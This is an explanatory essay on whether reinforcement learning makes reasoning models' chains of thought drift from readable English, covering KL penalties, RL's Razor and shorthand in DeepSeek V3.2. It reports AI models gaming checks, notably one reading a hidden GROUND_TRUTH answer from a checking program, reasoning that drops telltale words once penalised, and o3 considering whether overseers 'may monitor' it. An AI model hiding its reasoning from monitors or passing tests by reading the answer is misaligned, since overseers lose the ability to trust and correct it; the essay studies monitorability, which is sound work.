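# Whether shared weights and the pretraining prior limit language drift in AI reasoning

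## How reasoning text is trained and what it means for it to drift

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it writes a final answer for the user. The same network writes both, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Developers read the chain of thought, or have a second model read it, to check how the model reached its answer and whether the text contains any plan to cheat or deceive. This check depends on the chain of thought staying fairly close to ordinary language, but the most important stage of training usually rewards only the answer. Researchers disagree about how far the wording will drift as a result.

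### From base model to reasoning model

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of mostly human writing. The resulting base model assigns a probability to any continuation of a text, and it assigns a far higher one to a sentence a person might write than to a string of random words. This bias toward text a person might write is called the pretraining prior.

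The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by mid-training on 100 billion. Mid-training has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training, that mixes code, mathematics and instructions into general text. The Olmo team also included "thinking traces" (worked reasoning) in the mid-training mix to prepare the model for later stages. They used the name "Olmo 3 Base" only for the model produced after mid-training and a further stage on long documents. A published "base" model may therefore have already been trained on a good deal of worked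 reasoning, which matters if it is used as a sample of the plain human prior.

Next, in supervised fine-tuning, the network learns to imitate example texts token by token. For the Think version of Olmo 3, these included synthetic examples with long thinking traces. The team then trained on pairs of better and worse responses, and finished with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which uses problems whose answers can be checked, such as mathematics and code. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) splits RLVR's computing work into a generator, which samples attempts from the model, and a trainer, which updates the network on them. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the stages up to the long documents took about 47 days and the later stages about nine. The team also released RL-Zero models, which go straight from Olmo 3 Base to reinforcement learning without an imitation stage.

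*Primitives and Paths* (2026) argues that mid-training can supply the skills that reinforcement learning then exploits, combines and amplifies. Part of the dispute over language drift is whether this also holds for wording.

### What a reward on the answer does to the words before it

*On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses a problem similar to this one as an illustration. Sarah buys three notebooks at $4 each and two pens at $2 each. How much does she spend? Suppose the model makes four attempts (invented for this example), and the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

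| Chain of thought | Answer | Reward | Push |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notebooks cost 12 and the pens cost 4, so she spends 16. | 16 | 1 | +0.25 |
| nbk 12, pen 4, tot 16 | 16 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Notebooks 12, lantern, pens 4, together 16. | 16 | 1 | +0.25 |
| The notebooks cost 12 and the pen costs 2, so she spends 14. | 14 | 0 | −0.75 |

The last column is the reward minus the group's average, 0.75. GRPO, a common training algorithm that Sullivan and Koller use in a variant, works from this kind of comparison. (Its usual form also divides by the spread of the rewards, which rescales all four pushes alike.) The probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so its logarithm is a sum:

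log p(attempt) = Σ log p(token | the problem and all earlier tokens)

The trainer changes the weights to raise or lower this sum in proportion to the push, so every token in an attempt gets the same multiplier. "Lantern" gets the same +0.25 as the correct "12" beside it, and the tidy English of the fourth attempt gets −0.75, including its correct first step.

If "lantern" turns up equally often in right and wrong attempts, its gains and losses cancel on average. But they don't cancel exactly in a finite batch, and an outcome-only reward has no term that pulls the wording back afterwards. The forum post *Vestigial reasoning in RL* argues that chains of thought will by default often include many tokens that don't help the model succeed. If all four attempts had been right, every push would have been zero. For this reason, the Olmo team discarded prompts that its model already solved too often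 to learn from.

Sullivan and Koller write the quantity that such training maximises as the probability of the right answer y given the problem x, summed over every possible chain of thought z:

π(y | x) = Σ π(z | x) · π(y | x, z)

A chain of thought affects that sum only through the answer it leads to, so good prose and gibberish contribute the same amount if they lead to 16 equally often.

Real training is rarely this pure. Many developers add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the model moves away from a reference model, or a length penalty, which lowers it for long chains of thought. Others deliberately leave the reasoning unsupervised. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explains that the company has tried to keep to a rule of not supervising the reasoning, because training then creates no direct incentive to hide misaligned aims in the chain of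 thought.

### KL divergence and its direction

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. For distributions P and Q over words w it is

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(w) · ln( P(w) / Q(w) )

in units called nats. It is zero when the two agree, and swapping P and Q generally changes the result. Imagine a point in a sentence where only two words are possible.

| Case | Human writers | Model | KL(human ‖ model) | KL(model ‖ human) |
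|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model nearly stops using a normal word | "total" 50%, "sum" 50% | "total" 99%, "sum" 1% | 1.61 | 0.64 |
| Model takes up an odd word | "total" 99.9%, "lantern" 0.1% | "total" 50%, "lantern" 50% | 0.69 | 2.76 |

In the first case, the model's text has lost only a synonym, so anyone can still read it. But KL(human ‖ model) grows without limit as the model's probability for "sum" falls towards zero, while KL(model ‖ human) never exceeds 0.69. In the second case, half the sentences mention a lantern, and KL(model ‖ human) is the large one instead.

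Sullivan and Koller define language drift as KL(human ‖ model), averaged over prompts and taken over the chain of thought and the answer together. This measure responds most strongly to human phrasings that the model has stopped producing, and they compare such drift to forgetting. The usual KL penalty is KL(model ‖ reference), which most heavily penalizes words that the model writes but the reference hardly ever would. A claim that drift is "bounded" or "unbounded" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the direction of the divergence. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that nobody can compute the distribution of human language, so their experiments instead measure how well other models can follow the text.

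### Four things called drift

Much of the argument about drift is confused because people use the word for quite different habits of writing.

One form of drift is human-style shorthand. In *The unintelligibility is ours: notes on chain of thought*, the pseudonymous writer 1a3orn gave ordering puzzles about animals to DeepSeek V3.2, an open-weight Chinese model. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs and the spaces after commas, and it abbreviated "dog" to "Dg". The result looks like somebody's notes, and a reader who has the puzzle can follow it without much trouble.

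In language mixing, words from a second language appear in the middle of a passage. The same model, reasoning in English, sometimes wrote 至少, Chinese for "at least", which made sense in context. According to figures from the evaluation group Apollo Research, cited in a comment under 1a3orn's post, 0.55% of the reasoning tokens of OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex were in a non-Latin script, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. Sullivan and Koller are unsure whether mixing counts as drift under their definition, since bilingual people do it too.

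Semantic drift is harder to see because the words are ordinary but their meanings have changed. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya tracked several words through part of the reinforcement learning of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. "Watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare at first, but became more frequent and increasingly referred to whoever or whatever might be grading or overseeing the model from outside its task. Finding these terms took extensive manual review. Sullivan and Koller describe a one-billion-parameter model that, after RLVR, treated the price of grooming a dog as the price of the dog, though in a model that small it is hard to tell a shifted meaning from a mistake.

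Reasoning text can also contain filler words, which are odd words repeated with no evident function. Some writers call them spandrels, after the evolutionary by-products. The usual example is o3's "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". Any reader will notice that something is wrong there, but "scoreboard" can go unnoticed for pages.

### Legibility, monitorability and faithfulness

Legibility is how well an outside reader, human or model, can follow the text. One way to score it is with a judge model, such as the one described in *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, which rates responses from 0 to 100 on things like grammar, word choice, non-English text and verbosity. This kind of grading will catch repetition like "disclaim disclaim". It is much less likely to catch a familiar word used in a new sense, because the sentence around it still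 reads well.

Reasoning text is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls chains of thought unfaithful when they are "inaccurate reflections of internal processes". Readable text can still be unfaithful. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* describes Anthropic research in which a model took a multiple-choice test with the expected answer leaked into its context. The model made up reasoning for its answer, even though it chose that answer because of the leak.

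Monitorability, a more practical notion, is how well a monitor can detect a given property of the model's behaviour from what it can observe. It always concerns a particular property, and oddly worded text can still be highly monitorable. In one transcript from OpenAI's post, the model is told not to use code, and its chain of thought reads "still using code to compute is parted of conversation—they may monitor". The grammar is broken, but a reader can still tell that the model is considering whether it will be caught.

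Chain-of-thought monitoring can also become less reliable for reasons that preventing language drift would not fix. Pachocki reports that OpenAI's ability to rely on this monitoring is "progressively diminishing", and he does not list strange wording among the causes. He says that reasoning now blends into messages to people, tools and other AI systems, many of which have to be supervised. He also says that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and have become much more capable without any written reasoning.

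### What the two sides claim

There are two separate reasons to expect chains of thought to stay readable. The first is that the pretraining prior limits drift. Reinforcement learning starts from a network that already has a strong tendency to produce human language, and if plain language leads to right answers, the reward does not particularly favor moving away from it. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* names this prior as the key reason why chains of thought are interpretable in the first place. The second is that the shared network limits drift. Because the same weights write the chain of thought and the final answer, training that keeps the answer readable should also help keep the reasoning readable. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) also describes this indirect pressure. Using two different networks for the reasoning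 and the answer would remove this second limit but not the first. The opposing claim is that enough reinforcement learning overcomes both.

1a3orn and nostalgebraist, both pseudonymous writers, are sceptical about drift. 1a3orn thinks that mid-training sets the style of the chain of thought, and that companies' costs and good training methods will both work against inhuman reasoning for as long as it is less efficient than English. nostalgebraist makes the weaker claim that present levels of capability don't determine legibility, which could vary with the starting point and the details of training, and treats o3 as the outlier among many readable models. Both rely much more on where training starts than on the shared network. Schoen, who works at Apollo Research, maintains that outcome-based training produces at least semantic drift unless developers act against it. A colleague quoted in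 The Cognitive Revolution's *RL's a Hell of a Drug* thinks Schoen has probably read more raw chain of thought than anyone alive. Arun Jose published a 2025 study of illegible passages in the output of reasoning models; by Sullivan and Koller's account, he found that performance fell considerably when he removed them. Sullivan and Koller argue that drift is a side effect of a model having to discover new behaviour to solve a task, and that it need not occur when the base model could nearly solve the task already.

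The disagreement is about how far the meanings of ordinary words move when training rewards only outcomes and developers take no countermeasures, and whether they move far enough for a monitor to miss what matters. Schoen writes that "literally no one is arguing for an ex nihilo new language", and 1a3orn, who wrote the post against that idea, accepts that models may pick up jargon. 1a3orn also concedes that the post contains no argument against aimless drift, in which the wording changes without becoming more efficient, but thinks such drift unlikely.

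## The argument that the pretraining prior keeps reasoning close to human language

People who expect little drift usually argue from where training starts and how hard it is to get far from there, without claiming that English is the best possible medium for reasoning. In the common version, as one forum commenter gave it, reinforcement learning that really worked would almost certainly produce its own language, but it is hard and can't optimise very far from what pretraining found, so the chains of thought that outsiders can read are still more or less English. The mathematics supports a good part of this argument, but the protection is much stronger against a wholly private language than against shifts in the meanings of a few ordinary words.

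### A model can reinforce only what it writes

The reinforcement learning described above is on-policy, so the model learns from attempts it has just written. Training doesn't directly make wording more or less likely if that wording never appears in those attempts. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes the same point that on-policy sampling confines learning to outputs that the base model already gives a non-negligible probability. A private code therefore has to appear by chance and help the model earn reward before training can reinforce it.

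An example with invented numbers shows how much this slows drift. Suppose that on some kind of problem, chains of thought in plain English lead to the right answer 60% of the time and a private code would do so 90% of the time, but the base model writes the code in only one attempt in a million. With 512 attempts per batch, the number Shenfeld and colleagues used (64 attempts at each of eight problems), the code would appear on average once in about 1,950 batches.

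Once the code is common enough to appear regularly, it spreads fast. Suppose that after each round of training, the model uses each style in proportion to its share of the correct attempts, and that fresh problems keep the success rates at 0.9 for the code and 0.6 for English. The odds of the code against English then grow by a factor of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, every round. Odds that start at one in a million would reach about one to one after 34 rounds. If the code succeeded only as often as English, the factor would be 1, and the odds would stay at one in a million apart from random fluctuations.

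One in a million is also too high an estimate for a real code. If a code needs three odd words, all used in senses that fit together, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance, the combination turns up once in a billion attempts, or about once every two million batches. A model could not plausibly arrive at a complete new language by chance in this way.

But a single odd word with a one-in-a-thousand chance turns up in roughly every second batch. If that word helps a little by itself, training can make it common, and the next odd word then needs only its own one-in-a-thousand chance. So the sampling argument is strong against a code that helps only when complete, but weak against one that can develop a word at a time. One commenter replying to 1a3orn made a similar objection, arguing that human languages drift rather than suddenly splitting off and competing with their parents, and that a language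 model's internal representation of each token shifts all the time as a side effect of its other learning. Semantic drift needs even less luck than a new word does, because a word like "scoreboard" is already in the vocabulary and a slightly stretched use of it is not unusual.

### What a KL penalty guarantees

The prior has a more formal kind of protection when developers include a KL penalty. For one problem, let a stand for a whole attempt (chain of thought and answer), R(a) for its reward, π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026), for example, the reference is a frozen copy of the model as it was when reinforcement learning began. Training tries to maximise

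J(π) = Σ π(a) · R(a) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short derivation of the best possible policy. Define a new distribution

π\*(a) = π_ref(a) · exp(R(a)/β) / Z

in which Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

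R(a) = β ln π\*(a) − β ln π_ref(a) + β ln Z

Putting this into J makes the π_ref terms cancel, and what remains is

J(π) = β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π\*)

The first term doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum is at π = π\*. This best policy is the reference model with each attempt's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), then rescaled so the probabilities sum to 1.

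For any two attempts a and b, Z cancels:

π\*(a) / π\*(b) = π_ref(a) / π_ref(b) · exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

If the two rewards are equal, the last factor is 1 and the optimal trained model keeps the reference model's proportions. In the three correct attempts at Sarah's shopping problem, for example, if the reference model wrote the plain sentence a thousand times as often as the one with the stray "lantern", the optimal trained model would too. The same holds for whole styles of reasoning that are equally likely to lead to a right answer. This is the best version of the claim that the prior determines the wording when rewards are equal, and it is exactly true at the optimum.

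The formula also limits how far the whole distribution can move. The reference model itself pays no penalty, so the optimum has to earn at least enough extra reward to cover its own. With rewards between 0 and 1, the extra reward can't be more than 1, which gives

KL(π\* ‖ π_ref) ≤ 1/β

If the reference model already solves 60% of problems, only 0.4 remains to be gained and the limit falls to 0.4/β.

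A similar calculation shows how easily a useful style could take over. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) gives the optimum for actions with an expected reward. If we treat "write in English" and "write in the code" as two such actions, with their success rates as the rewards, the odds of the code grow by a factor of exp(difference in success rate/β).

| β | Limit for the whole text | Limit per token over 10,000 tokens | Extra success that brings a one-in-a-million style level with English |
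|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 nats | 0.001 nats | more than 100 points, so impossible |
| 0.01 | 100 nats | 0.01 nats | about 14 points |
| 0.001 | 1,000 nats | 0.1 nats | about 1.4 points |
| 0 | none | none | any lead at all |

Even at a realistic β of 0.001, the KL penalty rules out a complete private language. Suppose the model wrote all 10,000 tokens of its reasoning in a code, and the reference model gave each token a probability of one in a thousand. Each token would add ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats, to the KL divergence, for a total of 69,000. Multiplied by β, this is a penalty of 69, while the reward is at most 1. The true penalty would be lower, because the reference model would give the code's tokens higher probability as more of the code appeared in its context, but it would have to be 69 times lower to match the maximum reward. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) proves a more general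 result for a related training method, showing that if the model departs from the reference at a constant fraction of positions, the KL divergence grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

A divergence of 1,000 nats still leaves room for about 145 odd words at 6.9 nats each. In a 10,000-token chain of thought, that is one every 69 tokens, which is plenty to confuse a reader. Making a rare word more common adds even less divergence. If the reference model uses "scoreboard" once in 10,000 tokens and the trained model uses it once in 1,000, the divergence over a chain of thought of the same length is about 14 nats. If the word keeps its old frequency and most of its old neighbours but refers to something new, there may be hardly any divergence to penalise.

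The limit of 1/β is the most drift the penalty could tolerate and doesn't predict how much will happen. At the exact optimum, the model departs from the reference only where doing so earns reward. Real training stops short of the optimum, however, and at β = 0.001 the pull back towards the reference is slight. A chain of thought whose log-probability is 10 nats higher than under the reference model loses 0.01 of reward. The penalty is useful when every attempt in a group is right, because it still acts while the reward gives no push.

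GRPO usually weakens the penalty further by dividing the reward by its standard deviation, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes. *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) notes that multiplying the reward and β by the same factor leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Dividing the reward by its standard deviation therefore has the same effect as multiplying β by it. For a problem that the model solves half the time, the standard deviation is 0.5, so a nominal β of 0.001 becomes an effective β of 0.0005. For a problem that it solves once in a hundred attempts, the standard deviation is about 0.1 and the effective β is about 0.0001, which would put the limit near 10,000 nats. These figures apply to one moment in training, not its end point, because the standard deviation changes as the model improves. Still, the penalty is weakest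 on hard problems, where a model has the most reason to try something new.

### When developers drop the penalty

With β at zero, there is no longer a single best policy. Every policy that always answers correctly gets the same reward, whether its reasoning reads like a textbook or like o3's least readable output, and which one the model learns depends on the path of training. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising expected reward by itself pushes the model to concentrate on a few outcomes, and that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning to do so.

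Without the penalty, the model can also lose ordinary phrasing permanently. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that, with a penalty and a reference model that gives every output some probability, the optimum also gives every output some probability. This guarantee is very weak for wrong attempts, whose probability can shrink by a factor of up to e^1000 at β = 0.001. It is much stronger for correct attempts, because Z never exceeds exp(1/β), so every attempt that earns the full reward is at least as probable at the optimum as in the reference model. Human phrasing that leads to right answers therefore can't disappear at that optimum. With β at zero it can, and Sullivan and Koller's measure of drift is most sensitive to this kind of loss.

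Published training recipes differ in whether they include a KL penalty. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) set β to 0.001 for GRPO and another method, RLOO. For DAPO, a popular 2025 recipe, they followed its designers' recommended settings, which remove the KL term. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained their language models without a penalty, while *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* keeps one. The formal guarantee therefore covers only some current training. For models trained without a penalty, the case for the prior has to rest on the effects of on-policy learning alone.

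### Evidence that reinforcement learning moves models only a little

Shenfeld and colleagues studied why models forget old skills when they learn new ones. They trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, and a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model on picking up a can. Some copies learned by supervised fine-tuning and others by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. They trained dozens of models with different settings, then compared how well each did the new task and how much ability it had lost on unrelated ones, such as general-knowledge questions and programming. The models trained by reinforcement learning kept nearly all their earlier ability as they improved, while those trained by supervised fine-tuning showed a clear loss, most of all when the new task was mathematics.

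Because training large models until they stop changing takes a lot of compute, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the cause in a tiny network that sorts images of digits into even and odd. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even number, so many answers were equally right, just as many wordings can lead to the same sum. They trained the network about 500 times with each method. How much it forgot depended on KL(original ‖ trained), measured on the new task, and the relation was nearly the same for every method. A fitted curve had an R² of 0.96. The same kind of curve had an R² of 0.71 in the language models, a weaker fit that the team attributes to noisy estimates. Sullivan and Koller define language drift using the same direction of divergence, but Shenfeld and colleagues measured it from the model at the start of their training, not from human writers.

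They then asked which part of reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small. On the chemistry questions, they compared GRPO with a simpler on-policy method that learns only from correct attempts, and with two methods that learn from other models' text, one of which also uses wrong examples. The two on-policy methods reached the same accuracy with much less divergence. Learning from the model's own writing kept the divergence small, while penalizing bad attempts made little difference. The algorithm itself didn't seem to matter either. When the team fine-tuned the small network to imitate the outputs of one trained by reinforcement learning, it forgot no more than the network it imitated.

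Shenfeld and colleagues base their theoretical explanation on what happens when only correct attempts are kept. Let S be the set of correct attempts and p(S) the base model's success rate. Of all the distributions that are always correct, the closest to the base model in KL(new ‖ base) is the base model restricted to S, with the relative probabilities within S unchanged. Its distance from the base model is −ln p(S), which is 0.51 nats for a success rate of 60%, 4.6 for one in a hundred, and 13.8 for one in a million. All three are far below the 1,000 nats that a weak KL penalty would allow. They prove that, under certain conditions, policy-gradient training (the family that includes GRPO) ends up at the closest always-correct policy that the model can represent, even with no KL penalty. They call this preference for nearby solutions RL's Razor.

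The theorem implies that the odds of the private code from earlier would rise by a factor of only 1.5 in total, from one in a million to one and a half in a million, and then stop. This is because training can keep the 60% of English attempts that were right and discard the rest. The calculation that gave 34 rounds assumed new problems, on which English attempts kept failing 40% of the time. A model can't select its correct attempts at a new problem because it doesn't know which they are, so it has to get better at solving such problems. The theorem covers only a fixed and finite set of outputs, so it doesn't establish how that improvement would affect the model's style.

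The proof also assumes that the policies a model can represent form a set with a particular geometry. According to the paper, neural networks don't generally meet this condition, which "may prevent exact convergence" to the nearest solution. In addition, the theorem limits KL(trained ‖ original), but KL(original ‖ trained) was the better predictor of forgetting.

RL's Razor also did not test long training. The language models went through their questions only once. The paper says that runs at that scale are hard to take to convergence, and that nobody knows how the relation behaves in frontier models. The evaluations scored only final answers, so they can't show whether the reasoning stayed readable. The paper is good evidence that a fairly short run of reinforcement learning changes a model much less than training it to imitate text it didn't write, but it doesn't show how much a run a hundred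 times as long would change the model.

Cai and colleagues looked more directly at the reasoning text, though they mainly studied how the model's weights changed during training. They broke down each layer's change, a large table of numbers, into separate directions ordered by size. They then kept only the largest direction, scaled it up to match the size of the full change, and added it to the original weights. On average this recovered 99.17% of the trained model's reasoning performance. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (imitation of a stronger model) did not show this pattern. Shenfeld and colleagues had found that all the methods they tried changed the weights in many directions. The two results are compatible, because a change can spread over many directions while one of them accounts for most of the improvement.

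A simple change in the weights could produce strange text, so Cai and colleagues' second measurement is more relevant to drift. They had models write chains of thought before and after reinforcement learning, always choosing the most probable next token, and calculated the base model's perplexity on each set. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Reinforcement learning left perplexity largely unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning and distillation raised it markedly.

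Cai and colleagues also marked every position where the base model would have picked a different token from the trained one. There were far fewer of these positions after reinforcement learning than after imitation, and the new tokens were typically "Alright" and "Let" at the start of an answer and "But" and "Wait" at turning points. The base model came close to the full model's performance when it continued from only the first 20 tokens of a chain of thought written by a model with the single-direction change. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly activates patterns of reasoning that the base model already had, though other researchers dispute this. On wording, at least, the result supports the argument for the prior, because the new tokens were common English words and the text was as predictable to the base model as its own.

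However, average perplexity can miss semantic drift. Suppose one token in a thousand is an odd word to which the base model gives a probability of one in 10,000. Those words add about 0.009 nats per token to the average, which raises perplexity by less than 1%. Always choosing the most probable token also hides odd words that a model writes only occasionally. The team stopped training once the average reward had failed to improve for five steps in a row, so the experiment doesn't show what happens in very long runs. Part of the contrast with imitation may come from the learning rate, which was ten times as high for supervised fine-tuning as for reinforcement learning. If the base model had already seen worked reasoning in mid-training, as Olmo 3 Base had, a steady perplexity shows that the text stayed close to that material, but not necessarily to human writing in general.

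### DeepSeek V3.2's shorthand

1a3orn examines the reasoning text itself. Many people expect that models under pressure to save tokens will compress their reasoning until nobody else can read it. DeepSeek V3.2's training included a length penalty, and its clipped notes on the animal puzzles look at first sight like a step in that direction.

1a3orn found that the model's abbreviations for animal names often took no fewer tokens than the full names. If the model were inventing a compressed language, its new words ought to take fewer tokens than the old ones.

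| Full word | Tokens | Abbreviation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | Dg | 2 |
| Fish | 1 | Fs | 2 |
| Cat | 1 | Ct | 1 |
| Bird | 1 | Bd | 1 |

An abbreviation might still save tokens later on, so 1a3orn also wrote out in full a 92-token passage of the model's shorthand, and the full version took 89 tokens. The shorthand therefore saved the model nothing, although leaving out vowels does save effort for someone writing by hand. 1a3orn's explanation is that the model's training data includes notes people wrote to themselves, and the model copies the habits of that writing whether or not they help.

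The occasional Chinese in the reasoning also supports this argument. A few times, 1a3orn came across characters that made no sense in context but sounded exactly like characters that would have. In one example, which another forum user had found, the model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道 ("also don't know"). Both 到 and 道 are pronounced dào, and someone who types Chinese by sound on a Latin keyboard can easily choose the wrong one. A language model doesn't use a keyboard, so it must have learned the error from people who do. There would be no reason for such an error to appear in a newly invented code.

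This typing error is the best single piece of evidence for a human source, but it involves only a handful of characters in one model. The token counts come from only a few abbreviations and one passage, and they are evidence against purposeful compression, not against change in general. DeepSeek V3.2 is also an imperfect test of the prior because its training rewarded keeping to one language, which may explain some of its steady English.

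### How much room English has left

1a3orn doubts that future models would have to leave English even if they do come under real pressure to say more in fewer tokens. A good essay by George Orwell, the mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot or the pseudonymous blogger Gwern conveys far more per page than the average chain of thought, and people can still read it. By this reasoning, models' chains of thought could become much denser and remain in English.

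1a3orn also compares models with people, none of whom seem to have solved a hard problem by first inventing a new language for it. Lojban, a constructed language meant to be less ambiguous than ordinary ones, has played no part in important scientific discoveries. People do invent notation, as they did for calculus, but they add it to the language they already speak.

Commenters disputed the comparison. One pointed out that people have invented mathematical, logical and programming languages and regularly use them to solve problems. They added that people nearly always use language to communicate with someone, which keeps it intelligible, and that a chain of thought trained only for its results lacks this pressure. English text can also become unreadable to someone who doesn't know a notation added to it.

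Other replies agreed that the shorthand was human but denied that this made it safe. One commenter observed that writing can be technically English, and explicable in principle, but still very hard to follow. Another compared the chains of thought of models that have had capabilities training but not yet safety training to private notes typed on a phone, in a shorthand that has changed over the years until probably nobody else could read it. A third thought this was the most likely way for a chain of thought to become useless as evidence of misalignment without the model ever intending to hide anything. Spare capacity in English doesn't help much here, because the phone notes, unlike Orwell's prose, are written only for their author.

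The other main reply was that language can drift without becoming more efficient. The commenter who made it pointed to o3's filler words. Repeating a word can hardly save tokens, so efficiency probably doesn't explain why this text spread. On this view, o3's writing more likely changed slowly because nothing kept it humanlike. Showing that "Dg" takes more tokens than "Dog" doesn't answer this argument. If anything, it shows that a model under a length penalty can keep a habit that wastes tokens. 1a3orn's appeal to inefficiency and good training methods covers only habits that are less efficient than English. When different wordings work equally well, the optimum under a KL penalty would preserve the prior's proportions exactly, but this applies only to developers who use such a penalty and train until they get near the optimum.

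The prior can also change from one model to the next. 1a3orn expects developers to repeat cycles of mid-training and reinforcement learning, with each new model learning from the previous model's chains of thought, and accepts that if the old model's reasoning contains strange text, the new model's probably will too. A KL penalty does not prevent this, because it keeps the model close to the version that existed when reinforcement learning began. If that version had already learned to use "scoreboard" in a peculiar sense, the penalty would help preserve that usage.

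## The argument that one network writing both texts keeps reasoning readable

Using one network for both texts could keep reasoning readable for longer than the pretraining prior does, because developers keep training models to give clear answers. Experiments confirm that training on the answer can change the reasoning. But the change can also remove information that a monitor needs, and there is good evidence that one network can write its reasoning in one style and its answers in another.

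### How training on the answer reaches the reasoning

Suppose a developer trains a preference model, which predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and uses its ratings as a reward when training a language model. People tend to prefer answers they can follow, so training changes the language model's weights to make such answers more likely. The language model uses the same weights to write its chain of thought, so a change that makes "the pens cost 4" more likely than "pen 4" in an answer will tend to do the same in the chain of thought.

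Korbak and colleagues briefly mention this possibility as one of the ways monitorability could degrade. They list it alongside direct supervision of the reasoning, which might make the text reflect the model's decisions less faithfully. In the argument for readability, the same mechanism is a benefit.

They also mention two less direct routes. If human raters can see the reasoning, it may affect how they rate the answer, and a preference model trained on those ratings will pass the effect on. If developers use a monitor to find and fix tasks that models can cheat on, this may put a kind of evolutionary pressure on the reasoning over several training runs. Both routes would still exist if different networks wrote the two texts.

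A forum commenter who quoted this passage thought the concern reasonable but doubted that it explains why reasoning and ordinary output look alike. The commenter argued that most reasoning models learn to follow instructions through supervised fine-tuning before RLVR starts, so some of those habits would be expected to survive. RLVR then pushes the reasoning away from normal helpful writing, but not far enough to remove all resemblance. As an example, the commenter said that an ordinary DeepSeek model could easily write only "think" 20 times in its reasoning and then answer "Done", while DeepSeek R1, an early reasoning model, was likely to think for more than a minute. The commenter shared no transcripts, so this is only an anecdote.

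The two explanations predict different results from long training. A leftover habit of writing readably can only fade, while the effect of answer training lasts as long as that training continues. But this effect requires answer training to overlap with reasoning training. A developer might finish training a model to write clear answers and then run RLVR on mathematics for weeks, with a program checking only the final number. Nothing in that last stage rewards a well-written answer, so answer training no longer pushes the reasoning towards clarity through the shared weights.

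### What happened when researchers penalised only the answer

The research note *Optimizing the final output can obfuscate CoT* directly tests this transfer, which it calls feedback spillover. A team under Alex Turner and Alex Cloud used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on text puzzles.

In the first experiment, the model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learned which ones set off a detector. It then had to work out whether a new object would set off the detector, and give its answer with a brief explanation. The team penalized the word "detector" in the explanation but not in the reasoning. The word still became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it disappeared, even though the puzzle was about a detector.

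In the second experiment, the model couldn't solve the task honestly. It had to find the size of an island in a grid, but the team had changed the expected answer to a wrong number, so the model could pass only by looking up that number in the checking program or altering the program. When the team penalised the phrase "ground truth" in the model's visible explanations, the phrase almost vanished from its reasoning too. The model passed as often as before and still read the answer from a variable called GROUND_TRUTH.

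To check whether this happened only with penalties on a single phrase, the team instead based the penalty on a judge model's score of whether an explanation referred to reading the checking program. Such references became less common in both the explanations and the reasoning. The pass rate was 11 percentage points lower than without the penalty. That drop may be temporary, since a team member reported under the note that a run of 40,000 attempts reached a pass rate of 87%, compared with an average of 82.6% in the runs of 10,000.

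The team also tried using one network for the reasoning and another for the output, a setup the note calls "Mind+Face". It is a simplified version of a proposal by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. In the detector puzzle, the separation sometimes preserved the word in the reasoning, but the results varied widely from run to run. The shared weights probably cause some of the spillover, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

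Spillover can also occur through the reward, because reinforcement learning applies the same reward signal to every token in an attempt. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of explanations mention the detector when the reasoning mentions it, and 30% do when the reasoning doesn't. If each explanation that mentions the detector is penalized by 1, attempts that use the word in their reasoning lose 0.8 on average and the others lose 0.3. Training will then make the word rarer in the reasoning, whichever network wrote it. The note calls this conditional feedback spillover and leaves remedies for later work. This effect may explain why separate networks helped only sometimes.

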